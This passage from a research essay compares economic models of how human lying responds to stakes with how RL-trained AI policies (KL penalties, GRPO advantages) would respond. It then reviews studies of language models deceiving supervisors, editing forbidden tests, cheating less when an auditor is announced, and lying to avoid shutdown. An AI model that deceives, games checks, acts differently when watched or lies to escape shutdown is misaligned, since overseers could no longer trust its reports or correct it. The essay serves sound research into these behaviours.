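Ordinary penalties would not keep lying flat as the stakes rise. A constant 10% chance of losing the prize still leaves 90% of its expected value, so lying would increase with the stake. A 10% chance of a $40 penalty works like an extra $4 of intrinsic cost, so lying would still increase with the stake. Fear can cancel the temptation of a larger prize only if that prize makes detection seem more likely or the consequences seem worse, as Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest the $50 prize did.

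But lying can also stay flat if fear grows only in proportion to the prize. Suppose fear costs a person $kX$ when the prize is $X$, so that they lie when $(1-k)X > C$, where $C$ is their intrinsic cost of lying. Someone with $k = 1.2$ and $C = \$30$ never lies in the cheating game, whatever the prize. In the mind game, where $k$ is zero, the same person lies for $50. If most people with moderate intrinsic costs are this fearful, lying will be flat in the cheating game and rise with the prize in the mind game. Fear has to grow faster than the prize only if lying falls at high prizes, and the San Diego fall at $50 could have been chance.

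### Guilt that grows with the sum

Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed a different explanation, *self-concept maintenance*. People want the money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as that self-image allows. Guilt therefore grows with the sum taken.

In *Lies in Disguise*, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016) worked out how such costs affect choices. If guilt is proportional to the money taken, a person lies when $X > \theta X$, where $X$ is the prize and $\theta$ is the guilt per unit of money. The prize cancels out, so people with $\theta$ below 1 lie for any sum, people with $\theta$ above 1 never lie, and the share who lie stays the same whatever the stakes.

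If guilt grows with the square of the money gained by lying, people limit how much they take. In one of Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's examples, guilt equals two-ninths of that square. A person overclaims by two steps when each step up the payoff scale is worth 1 unit of money, and by one step when each is worth 2, so the gain is 2 units either way. Once a single step is worth more than 4.5 units, the person stops lying. This fits the smaller lies that people told at higher payoffs in Berlin and Rennes. But in a game with a single prize, people with this kind of guilt would stop lying as the prize grew, so the average would stay flat only if other people started lying.

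Guilt about taking money shouldn't depend on who can check the die, so neither version predicts any difference between the cheating game and the mind game, unless the mind game makes a lie easier to excuse. Suppose it cut everyone's guilt to a quarter. If guilt were purely proportional, people with $\theta$ between 1 and 4 would start lying in the mind game, but just as many people would lie for $1 as for $50.

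A response to stakes appears if people also have a fixed cost of lying. In the cheating game, someone with a fixed cost of $8 and guilt of $1.20 per dollar gained would not lie for any prize. If the mind game cuts both costs to a quarter, they lie when $0.7X > 2$, so they would lie for $5 but not for $1. Guilt can explain the San Diego results if it has a fixed part and a part that grows with the sum, and if the mind game weakens both.

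### The cost of seeming dishonest

People may also dislike looking like liars to someone who can't prove anything. Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, combine a fixed lying cost with a cost that depends on how likely an observer thinks it is that the report is false. In a game with one prize, a loser lies when

$$X - C - Rq > 0,$$

where $q$ is the share of winning claims that are false and $R$ is what it would cost the person to be known for certain as a liar. Abeler and colleagues use a similar model, as do Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel.

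Abeler and colleagues found good evidence that people lie less when a lie would look more suspicious. They had students draw a chip from an envelope in private and report whether it was worth £4 or £10. In one group, 10% of the chips were worth £10, and in the other, 60% were. Anyone who drew £4 could gain £6 by lying, so a fixed lying cost predicts the same rate of lying in both groups. But the implied share of liars was 39% when £10 chips were rare and 67% when they were common. About three-quarters of the £10 reports were false in the first group and about a third in the second, so a false report was less suspicious in the second group.

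In a second test, Abeler and colleagues led some students to expect that many others would claim £10, which should make the claim look more suspicious. Of these students, 49% claimed it, compared with 55% of those led to expect fewer such claims. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance.

If $R$ stays the same, suspicion cannot also explain why lying barely rises with the prize. Dividing the condition by $X$ gives $1 - C/X - (R/X)q > 0$, so raising the prize has the same effect as reducing both costs. Khalmetski and Sliwka prove that lying then increases. Each additional liar makes winning claims less believable, which slows the increase but cannot stop it.

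The San Diego results show how weak this deterrent would be. At $1, about a third of the winning claims in the basic cheating game were false. For anyone who lied, $R/3$ must have been at most $1, so their $R$ was at most about $3. Khalmetski and Sliwka assume that $R$ is the same for everyone. In that case, even if every participant claimed to have won, which would make five-sixths of the claims false, suspicion would cost each liar no more than $2.50, which could hardly discourage anyone from lying for $50.

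Abeler and colleagues let $R$ differ between people, so some can care far more about suspicion than others. But if a third of winning claims are false, suspicion alone deters someone from lying for $50 only if their $R$ is above $150. A flat response would again require nearly everyone to have either very low or very high costs.

### What happens to the fitted models when payoffs triple?

Khalmetski and Sliwka fitted their model to the original Zurich results. The best fit had $R$ at 3.65 francs and an average lying cost of about 2.4 francs. With these values, the model gives a standardized report of 0.40, almost the same as the actual 0.41.

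If the payoffs triple and these costs stay fixed, the predicted standardized report rises to 0.89 and the predicted share of people claiming the maximum rises from 36% to 78%. The actual tripling in Zurich had no such effect. The model fits behaviour at one payoff level very well, but with costs fixed in francs it badly overestimates the effect of raising the stake.

Abeler and colleagues' fitted model does not address this problem. It uses payoffs from 1 to 6, a lying cost of 3 for everyone, and values of $R$ spread evenly between 0 and 12. When they apply it to the experiment with chips, they replace £4 and £10 with 1 and 6 to keep the same scale. Their comparison of theories also does not include a prediction about stake size.

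With 60% winning chips, their fitted model implies that about 60% of losers lie. If the payoffs triple and the costs stay fixed, all of them lie, because the gain from lying is then 15, the most that lying could cost even someone with the highest $R$ who was certain to be disbelieved. If the costs triple along with the payoffs, lying doesn't change, but that assumes what the model would need to explain.

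To make their model fit a weak response to stakes, Khalmetski and Sliwka suggest adding a cost for each step by which a person exaggerates and letting that cost increase with the value of a step. If every extra dollar per step adds a dollar of discomfort, lying stays flat. If it adds more than a dollar, lying falls. But this cost is intrinsic and grows with the sum, much like the guilt in Mazar and colleagues' explanation, so lying should stay flat in the mind game too.

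### When observers might check

An observer who sees only the claims knows no more about an individual in the cheating game than in the mind game. If participants are sure that nobody can see the die, the cost of seeming dishonest gives them no reason to behave differently in the two games.

Khalmetski and Sliwka also consider what happens if the experimenter might check the draw. If the chance of a check is $v$, the reputational cost of a lie in a one-prize game becomes

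$$R\,[v + (1-v)q].$$

The liar is exposed if the experimenter checks and only suspected if not. Reducing $v$ lowers the cost of lying, so people should lie more when a draw is private than when it is recorded, and they do. They should also lie somewhat more in the mind game than in the cheating game if they suspected a hidden camera in the cheating game.

Khalmetski and Sliwka fitted their original model separately to recorded and private draws from Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel's experiment. If people expect that a recorded draw might be checked, the estimates for recorded draws should show less concern about suspicion and a higher lying cost, and they did. The estimate of $R$, the concern about suspicion, was 2.45 with a record and 3.18 without one. Taken literally, that difference implies a 23% chance of a check, which should raise the lying cost by only about 0.7. The estimated average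 cost rose by about 4, so the record seems to discourage lying much more than this account of reputation can explain.

If people think a check is more likely when the prize is larger, their reputational cost will grow with the stake. But that cost can never exceed $R$, so it can stop someone with no intrinsic lying cost from lying for $50 only if being known as a liar would be at least as bad for them as losing $50. This model is a version of Kajackaite and Gneezy's explanation, with embarrassment in place of punishment.

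Reputation could also depend on what a lie reveals about a person's character. In another model by Abeler and colleagues, people care how much observers think they mind lying. In a related model from *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024), people want to appear moral, and some lies carry more stigma than others.

In models like these, the stigma could grow with the prize. Suppose that 20 of 100 people have no lying cost, 60 have a cost of $10, and 20 have a cost of $200. For $1, only the 20 with no cost lie, and the other 80 have an average cost of $57.50. For $50, 80 people lie, with an average cost of $7.50, and the other 20 have a cost of $200. The gap between the average costs of liars and honest people widens from $57.50 to $192.50, so someone who cares about appearing moral has more to lose by lying for $50. With other distributions, the gap could shrink. But observers learn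 the same things from claims in the mind game, so this kind of stigma doesn't explain why only the cheating game would show a flat response to stakes.

### Being thought to have taken a lot

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg propose *perceived cheating aversion*, meaning that people care about how much money others think they have gained by cheating. In a game with one prize, a loser weighs the gain $X$ from lying against a cost of $\theta Xq$. Both are proportional to the prize, so its size does not affect the decision. They prove that the possible equilibria are the same at any stake, which they note fits the Zurich result when payoffs tripled.

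With a one-in-six chance of winning, $\theta$ above 1.2, and winners who always claim their prize, the equilibrium share of losers who lie is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{5(\theta-1)}.$$

If $\theta$ is 2.5, about 13% of losers lie, as in the basic San Diego cheating game. Everyone can have the same preferences in this equilibrium, because enough people lie to make the others indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A flat response to stakes therefore doesn't require a split between people with very low and very high costs of lying.

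The model also fits the results of the original Zurich game fairly well. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg describe its predictions with $\theta = 3$ as "eerily similar" to those results. It predicts that 37.5% of people claim 5 francs and 27% claim 4, compared with the actual 35% and 27%. But it predicts that fewer than 2% claim nothing, when 6.4% did. This suggests that some people avoid lying for reasons other than how much they appear to have taken.

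The model often has several equilibria, so a higher stake could still change behaviour by moving people from one to another. The theory doesn't predict when this would happen.

If the observer can see the draw, perceived cheating becomes actual cheating, and the model works like proportional guilt. People with $\theta$ above 1 should be honest, so the model correctly predicts less lying when the draw is recorded. But in the mind game, an observer sees the same kind of claim as in the cheating game and has the same reason to doubt it, so the model predicts the same amount of lying in both games, with no effect of the prize in either.

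Zurich students did not all claim the maximum when they took their money anonymously from envelopes, although removing the observer should have led them to do so. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg suggest that people may act as their own audience and avoid claims that would look dishonest if someone saw them. They see this as one way to formalize self-concept maintenance. This idea explains why anonymity made little difference, but it makes the San Diego result harder to explain, because people would imagine the same audience in the mind game.

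### Predictions compared

Lying rose with the prize in the San Diego mind game, which counts against any model in which the prize cancels out of the decision to lie. Lying stayed flat in the cheating game, which counts against models in which all the costs of lying are fixed, unless almost nobody has a moderate cost. Fear of exposure that grows with the prize can explain both results, as can guilt that becomes easier to excuse in the mind game. These conclusions hold only if the difference between the two games is real.

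The table assumes that the cost of lying varies from person to person. The guilt rows also assume that the mind game doesn't make lies easier to excuse.

| Model | Higher stake in the cheating game | Private draw instead of a recorded one | Mind game instead of the cheating game | Higher stake in the mind game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lying cost | More lying | No change | No change | More lying |
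| Fixed cost plus fear that grows faster than the stake | More lying, then less | More lying | More lying | More lying |
| Guilt proportional to the sum | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Guilt that grows faster than the sum | Less lying | No change | No change | Less lying |
| Fixed lying cost plus a fixed cost of seeming dishonest | More lying | More lying | More lying only if people suspect a check | More lying |
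| Perceived cheating aversion | No change | More lying | No change | No change |
| Experimental results | Little change | More lying | More lying in San Diego | More lying in San Diego |

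## Why does a reward-maximising AI policy respond to stakes differently?

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores an AI system's actions with a number called the reward and adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *reward-maximising policy* takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, so guilt, embarrassment and fear of exposure affect its choice only if the reward accounts for them. Economists had to add these feelings to their models to explain why people don't claim all the money they could get by lying. If the reward leaves them out, whether the policy lies depends only on the possible rewards and the chance of detection.

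### A threshold instead of a slope

Suppose a lie earns $G$ more reward than the truth, a checker detects it with probability $p$, and detection costs $D$. Lying changes the expected reward by $G - pD$, so the policy lies when

$$G > pD.$$

The economic approach to law enforcement, which Gary Becker began in 1968, uses the same comparison. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the chance of detection needed to deter someone equals the benefit of the offence divided by the penalty.

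The next table applies the rule to rewards with the same sizes as the San Diego prizes.

| Reward gap ($G$) | No penalty | 10% chance of losing 100 | 10% chance of losing 20 times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always lies | Never lies | Never lies |
| 5 | Always lies | Never lies | Never lies |
| 20 | Always lies | Always lies | Never lies |
| 50 | Always lies | Always lies | Never lies |

With no penalty, the policy lies as much as it can at every stake. Its behaviour, like people's, doesn't change with the stake, but its standardized report in a cheating game would be 1, while people in the pooled data averaged 0.234. With a fixed penalty, the policy switches from never lying to always lying at a gap of 10. With a penalty that grows in proportion to the gap, it never lies at any stake.

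A reward-maximising policy has no disincentive to lie outside its rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same factor therefore doesn't change whether it lies, because $3G > p \times 3D$ holds exactly when $G > pD$ does. Tripling the payoffs in Zurich was different, because any fixed disincentive outside the payoffs stayed the same.

Recording the draw doesn't change how a reward-maximising policy behaves either, unless the record can lead to a penalty. If none of the games punished lies, the policy would lie equally in an observed game, an ordinary cheating game and a mind game, whereas people lie less when the experimenter can check.

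A developer could build something like exposure concern into the reward by checking high-stakes answers more often. With a penalty of 100, the developer has to check more than 1% of answers to deter lies when the gap is 1, and more than half when the gap is 50. Raising the penalty instead may not work. In two of the monitoring regimes that *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* analyses, a higher penalty doesn't reduce offences, because the overseer responds by checking less.

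The rule uses the true chance of detection, but a system that plans ahead has to act on an estimate. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that can consider only a limited range of estimates. If the reward is 10 for an undetected lie, 5 for the truth and −10 for a detected lie, lying has the higher expected reward when the chance of detection is below 25%. If the true chance is 40% but the agent can't consider anything above 20%, it settles on 20% as the closest fit to its experience and keeps lying, however often the checker catches it. An agent that can consider anything from 10% to 50% would learn the true figure after lying enough times. But in the theory, that agent can still go back to lying, because honest answers give it no evidence about detection.

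### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often discourage the trained model from drifting too far from the model they started with, called the *reference policy*. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and subtract it from the reward with a weight $\beta$. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

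$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Adding a constant $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, and setting the derivative for each answer $y$ with reward $R(y)$ to zero, gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

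So each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Dividing the probability of the lie by the probability of the truth removes the constants:

$$\text{log-odds of lying} = \text{log-odds under the reference policy} + \frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}.$$

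If the reference policy lies 1% of the time, the odds of a lie are 1 to 99. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies those odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the policy lies about 7% of the time. The table continues the calculation and changes the two other quantities one at a time.

| Reward gap | Starts at 1%, β = 0.5 | Starts at 0.01%, β = 0.5 | Starts at 1%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.07% | 99.6% |
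| 2 | 36% | 0.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | 97% | 23% | Nearly 100% |

This policy's lying rate rises steeply with the reward gap between lying and honesty. The low starting rate works much like a fixed lying cost, since the gap must reach $\beta \log 99$, or 2.3, before the model lies half the time. But this protection is weak, because making lies a hundred times rarer at the start only doubles the gap needed, to 4.6.

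Multiplying all the rewards by one factor does change this policy's behaviour, because it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that factor. A risk of detection reduces the gap to $G - pD$. With a gain of $G = 4$ and a 10% chance ($p = 0.1$) of losing $D = 20$, the net gap is 2, and the lying rate falls from 97% to 36%.

Only the policy that solves the maximisation problem is guaranteed to behave this way. Training approaches that policy in many small steps and may stop before reaching it. Training also adjusts one network that answers every prompt, so rewards on one question can change the answers to another.

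Many developers also leave out the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty is common when a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, because that model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. This concern doesn't apply when a fixed rule checks the answers, as in much training on mathematics, so developers can set $\beta$ to zero, and the best policy then follows the threshold rule again.

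### Training that removes the size of the stake

A large reward gap may never reach the model in full. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, the model answers each prompt several times, and training compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

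$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Suppose a model lies in two of its eight answers, each lie earns $R$, and honest answers earn nothing. The mean reward is $0.25R$ and the standard deviation is $0.433R$, so each lie has an advantage of $0.75R/0.433R = 1.73$. The $R$ cancels, so a lie worth 100 gets the same reinforcement as a lie worth 1. The advantage depends on how rare the rewarded answer is in its group. A single lie among eight answers would get 2.65, and six lies would get 0.58 each. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives formulas for any number of rewarded answers.

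*SAPD* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, points out that the advantages in a group stay the same overall size even as the raw differences shrink towards zero, unless the developer adds a small constant to the denominator. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, a reason unrelated to lying. In their version, Dr. GRPO, each of the two lies has an advantage of $0.75R$, so the push towards lying grows in proportion to the stake.

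The division also changes the result when training includes a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses this case for rewards of 0 and 1. In each round, the log-odds move away from the reference policy by $1/(\beta\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, instead of by the gap divided by $\beta$. For a model that lies 1% of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-odds shift by about 20, which raises the lying rate from 1% to nearly 100% in one fully optimised round. Without the division, a gap of 1 raises the rate to 7%.

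GRPO can get the comparison between $G$ and $pD$ wrong when detection is rare, even though it preserves relative sizes within a group. Suppose a lie gains 1 and carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Lying lowers the expected reward by 9, so a reward-maximising policy tells the truth. But suppose GRPO trains on groups of two answers, one a lie and one honest. With two answers, as *GradAlign* (2026) notes, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. The lie gets an advantage of +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1 in the other, so on average training reinforces it, and would do so even if the penalty were a million.

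Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of $n$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. If four of the eight answers are lies and the checker catches none, the lies' advantages add up to +4. If it catches one, they add up to about −1.5. It catches at least one in only 4% of such groups, so on average training still strongly favours lying. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation also causes a related bias when a model has to predict random outcomes. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this error, because the full penalty of 1,000 then counts in the rare groups where it occurs.

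Combining several rewards can also erase their relative sizes. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them. If one reward measures task success and another penalises lies, this also cancels the raw size of the penalty, and the penalty's influence then depends on the weight the developer gives it after normalisation.

### Lies the model never tries

Training can only compare answers that the model has produced. If a model lies in 1% of its answers, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no lie, by Bay and Yearick's formula for groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Training learns nothing about lying from those groups. Liu and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where reinforcement learning has nothing to improve if a model never produces a correct solution.

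If a model starts out lying once in a million answers, the KL formula with $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 10 puts its best lying rate at 99.8%. But training on 100,000 groups of eight answers has about a 45% chance of never producing a lie, and in that case no reward for lying could have any direct effect. The model would then look indifferent to stakes because it rarely lied to begin with and, by chance, never lied during training. One early lie could change the outcome.

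### Training on both sides of the threshold

Researchers have tested the threshold by training models on rewards that favour or disfavour an unsupported answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to judge whether a computer program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. It could also answer "correct", which earned a reward without any check, so bluffing "correct" on a buggy program was always rewarded.

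A model earns a reward of $b$ for a bluff and $r$ for a confirmed bug, and the checker confirms a share $s$ of its attempts. Bluffing earns more when $b > sr$, so the model should stay honest when $sr/b$ is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction on two code models, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics where the model could say "I don't know". No training run with a ratio above 1 collapsed into bluffing. Some runs with lower ratios did, but others slightly below 1 stayed honest because the model became better at finding confirmable answers before bluffs replaced them. These runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov note would move the threshold.

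The same final rewards could also lead to different behaviour. At a ratio of 0.92, one model that trained on the harder logic puzzles from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and reached at most 47% after 160 steps. When the same model first trained under more generous rewards for honesty, it stayed at least 67% honest after the cut in all three runs. A reward-maximiser would respond only to the current rewards. Raising the reward for honesty didn't always help. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy.

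Penalties on wrong answers produce a similar threshold. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, with $\lambda$ now standing for the penalty. A model that is right with probability $c$ gains by answering when

$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

That is the rule $G > pD$ with a gain of 1, a chance $1-c$ of being wrong, and a loss of $1+\lambda$. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 20, above 95%. On logic puzzles, a model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and gave about 15% wrong answers. Penalties between 1 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%, and a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything. Under the rule, that was too much abstention if the model could have solved some of the easy puzzles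 with more than 95% confidence. The experiment shows that trained models respond to the size of a penalty. It doesn't show how they weigh a known falsehood, because a model that guesses wrong may not know the answer and so isn't necessarily lying.

### Why the human slope doesn't carry over

The weak average response in humans is poor evidence that AI systems, too, would lie only slightly more when the stakes rise. The average combines people with very different thresholds for lying, and such a mixture responds gradually even if each person switches abruptly. Suppose 100 people have thresholds spread evenly between $1 and $100. Raising the prize from $20 to $21 adds about one liar. If 100 copies of the same policy share a threshold of $20.50, the same increase turns all 100 from honest to dishonest. A policy can also respond gradually when its threshold varies between prompts, but that variation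 comes from its rewards and training, so there is no reason to expect it to match the spread among students in San Diego.

How people respond to stakes also seems to depend on costs that a reward-maximising policy lacks. People may hold back because they fear exposure more as the prize grows, or because their guilt grows with the sum. The policy has no guilt, and it has no such fear of exposure unless the chance of detection or the penalty rises with the payoff from lying. The argument against applying the human findings to the policy therefore doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

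There is also no exchange rate between dollars and reward. In the basic San Diego mind game, the implied share of liars rose from 18% at $1 to 39% at $50. If we treat the participants as a single policy with a KL penalty, $\beta$ is roughly $46. But a developer can choose any $\beta$ and any scale for the rewards, so we can't use the human figure to predict how steeply a model will respond to stakes.

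This section is about how lying changes with the stake, and a model may still lie less than people do. If the penalty is large enough and the checks are reliable, a reward-maximising policy is honest at stakes where many people cheat.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

The threshold rule assumes a policy that picks whatever earns the most reward, and training may not produce one. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting the reward. Turner doubts that reinforcement learning tends to produce such agents. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to a good score, so the policy may end up with a collection of habits rather than the goal of scoring well. Turner later limited the claim to a family of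 methods that includes PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO is based.

The difference matters when the stakes are new. Suppose a model is trained only on tasks where a lie gains 1 and the expected penalty from detection is 5, then meets a task where a lie would gain 50 with the same expected penalty. A policy that compares $G$ with $pD$ would lie at once, while a policy with a habit of honesty would stay honest until further training rewarded a lie. Similarly, a model that learned to bluff when bluffing increased its reward may keep bluffing out of habit after it no longer does.

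Others disagree with Turner. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Language models exploit flaws in their rewards as if pursuing reward, but training would reinforce a rewarded exploit whether or not the model had any notion of reward, so such exploits can't decide between the two views. A better test would be to change the reward, tell the model, and check whether its behaviour changes before any further training. Until someone settles the question, the threshold rule is safer as a description of what training pushes a model towards than as a prediction of how the model will respond to unfamiliar stakes.

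A model that learned from human writing may also begin with something like human reluctance to lie, which would appear in the KL formula as the log-odds under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy lies 2% of the time when a prompt mentions $1 and 1% of the time when it mentions $50, because people in its training text treat lying for large sums as more serious. If training then rewards both lies equally, with a gap of 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model ends up lying 53% of the time for $1 and 36% for $50. With a gap of 4, the rates would be 98% and 97%, and little of the reluctance would remain.

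In that example, the $50 is only text, and it affects the model through what it learned about such sums. The reward gap depends on how the developer scores the answers, so it rises with the $50 only if the developer makes the reward follow the sum in the prompt. Even then, the model may respond only weakly to the stated sum. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with varying penalties stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match models each trained on a single penalty.

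## What do language models do when the stated stakes or the chance of exposure change?

Language models lie more often when a prompt offers a reward for it, and some cheat less when the prompt warns that a person will check. Little is known about how much the size of the reward matters, because most researchers only compare a prompt that mentions a reward with one that doesn't. A prompt also only describes a reward, and researchers have to train the model to change the reward itself.

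### Adding a reward to the prompt

In an early demonstration in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader. The model made an insider trade and hid the real reason from its supervisor, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) recount in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The demonstration used only one scenario and one model, which is now old, and newer benchmarks cover many more.

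In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same facts, files and tools, but one added an incentive, pressure, a conflict between goals, or an "opportunity", meaning that checks were too weak to catch a lie. An agent counted as deceptive if, for example, it claimed to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file didn't exist. Another language model judged the transcripts and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100.

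When agents had to report what their tools had done, these additions raised the average rate of deception from about 10% to 51%. All four increased deception in every model. Incentives had the strongest effect in eight of the nine models, and pressure had the weakest in seven.

This doesn't mean that rewards matter more to models than exposure, because there is no common scale for comparing an incentive with a gap in the checks. A larger reward or a broader hint about the checks could reverse the order. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tested seven models on software tasks, found that pressure increased deception more than a stated reward did. The rate of active deception was 50% with a neutral prompt, 56% with a stated reward and 68% under pressure. For one model, GLM-5.2, the rate fell from 62.5% to 49% when a reward was offered.

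Stronger inducements can also reduce deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 59% with the incentive alone to 19% with all four, while refusals rose from 24% to 57%. The additions always came in the same order, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weaker checks, which should have increased deception if fear of exposure were the main restraint. Xu and colleagues suggest that several inducements together make the invitation to deceive more obvious. A very large stated reward might do the same, much as $50 for a lucky number may have made students in San Diego suspicious.

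### Telling the model that someone will check

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) varied the stated chance of exposure more directly. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so an honest agent would fail it. In half of the episodes, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every file change. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, or broke the specification to pass the contradictory test.

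The preregistered experiment had 600 episodes with five models, and Ozer and Nti later added Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3. The last column of the table shows how often a model's reasoning mentioned whether someone would notice, in the episodes where it cheated.

| Model | Cheated without the auditor | Cheated with the auditor | Considered detection when cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 72% |
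| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | At least 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | At least 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |

The auditor clearly affected cheating in two models and had little or no effect in three. The other two didn't cheat even without it. Across the five original models, the estimated effect was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. The results for individual models are exploratory, but Kimi's drop from cheating in 57 of 60 episodes without the auditor to 26 of 60 with it is too large to plausibly be chance.

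The models' stated motives were a poor guide to which of them would respond to being watched. In an earlier set of written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and never cited the risk of getting caught. DeepSeek and Qwen cited that risk or damage to their standing in 17 and 36 refusals, respectively. Yet of the three, only GPT-5.6 cheated less when an auditor was watching.

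An agent in this experiment could cheat without lying, by breaking the specification and admitting it. Kimi explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, and Gemini in none of its 120. The instructions were ambiguous, since they asked the agent to follow the specification but made acceptance depend on passing every test. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, there was no cheating in 280 new episodes. Much of the original cheating may therefore have been a guess about what the user wanted. An auditor's presence could change that guess as well as the expected penalty for cheating.

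The same experiment varied the pressure on the agent. Among the three original models that cheated, a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86%, but a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. The threat was the more severe consequence but had the smaller effect, so the models don't seem to have responded simply to severity.

*Law in Silico* (2025) tested several levels of stated punishment and found that simulated crime fell steadily as severity increased. But the models were predicting how people in a given country would behave. A model may predict that punishment deters people without responding to punishment in its own work.

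### Secret objects and false messages

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) built a guessing game that resembles the mind game. A model secretly picks an object from a short list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then copy the conversation several times and ask about a different object in each copy. If the model denies every object, it has contradicted its original choice.

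They changed only what the model stood to lose:

| Model | No stated loss | A "yes" loses the game | Losing also means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

This looks like a steep response to the stake in two models, though a threat of shutdown differs from losing a game in kind as well as size. The 300 games per condition are also less varied than they might seem, because they came from ten lists of objects presented in every possible order, and the list of planets alone supplied 120 of them. A denial in every copy doesn't prove that the model lied, since it could have broken the rule against switching objects and then answered truthfully about the new one. A person in the mind game can change their number in the same way.

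In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) used games closer to the sender–receiver game. Each of 18 models chose one of two actions and sent the other player a message about the choice. In the main version, a false message could win points at the other player's expense. In one comparison, every outcome was worth zero points. In another, the points stayed the same but the other player had already chosen, so a lie could achieve nothing.

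Changing the order of play removes the stake without changing the numbers in the prompt. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more when it could help them. Models that did better on reasoning tests tended to misrepresent their choices more. But the experiment only compares useful lies with useless ones, so it can't show whether models lie more for 50 points than for 5.

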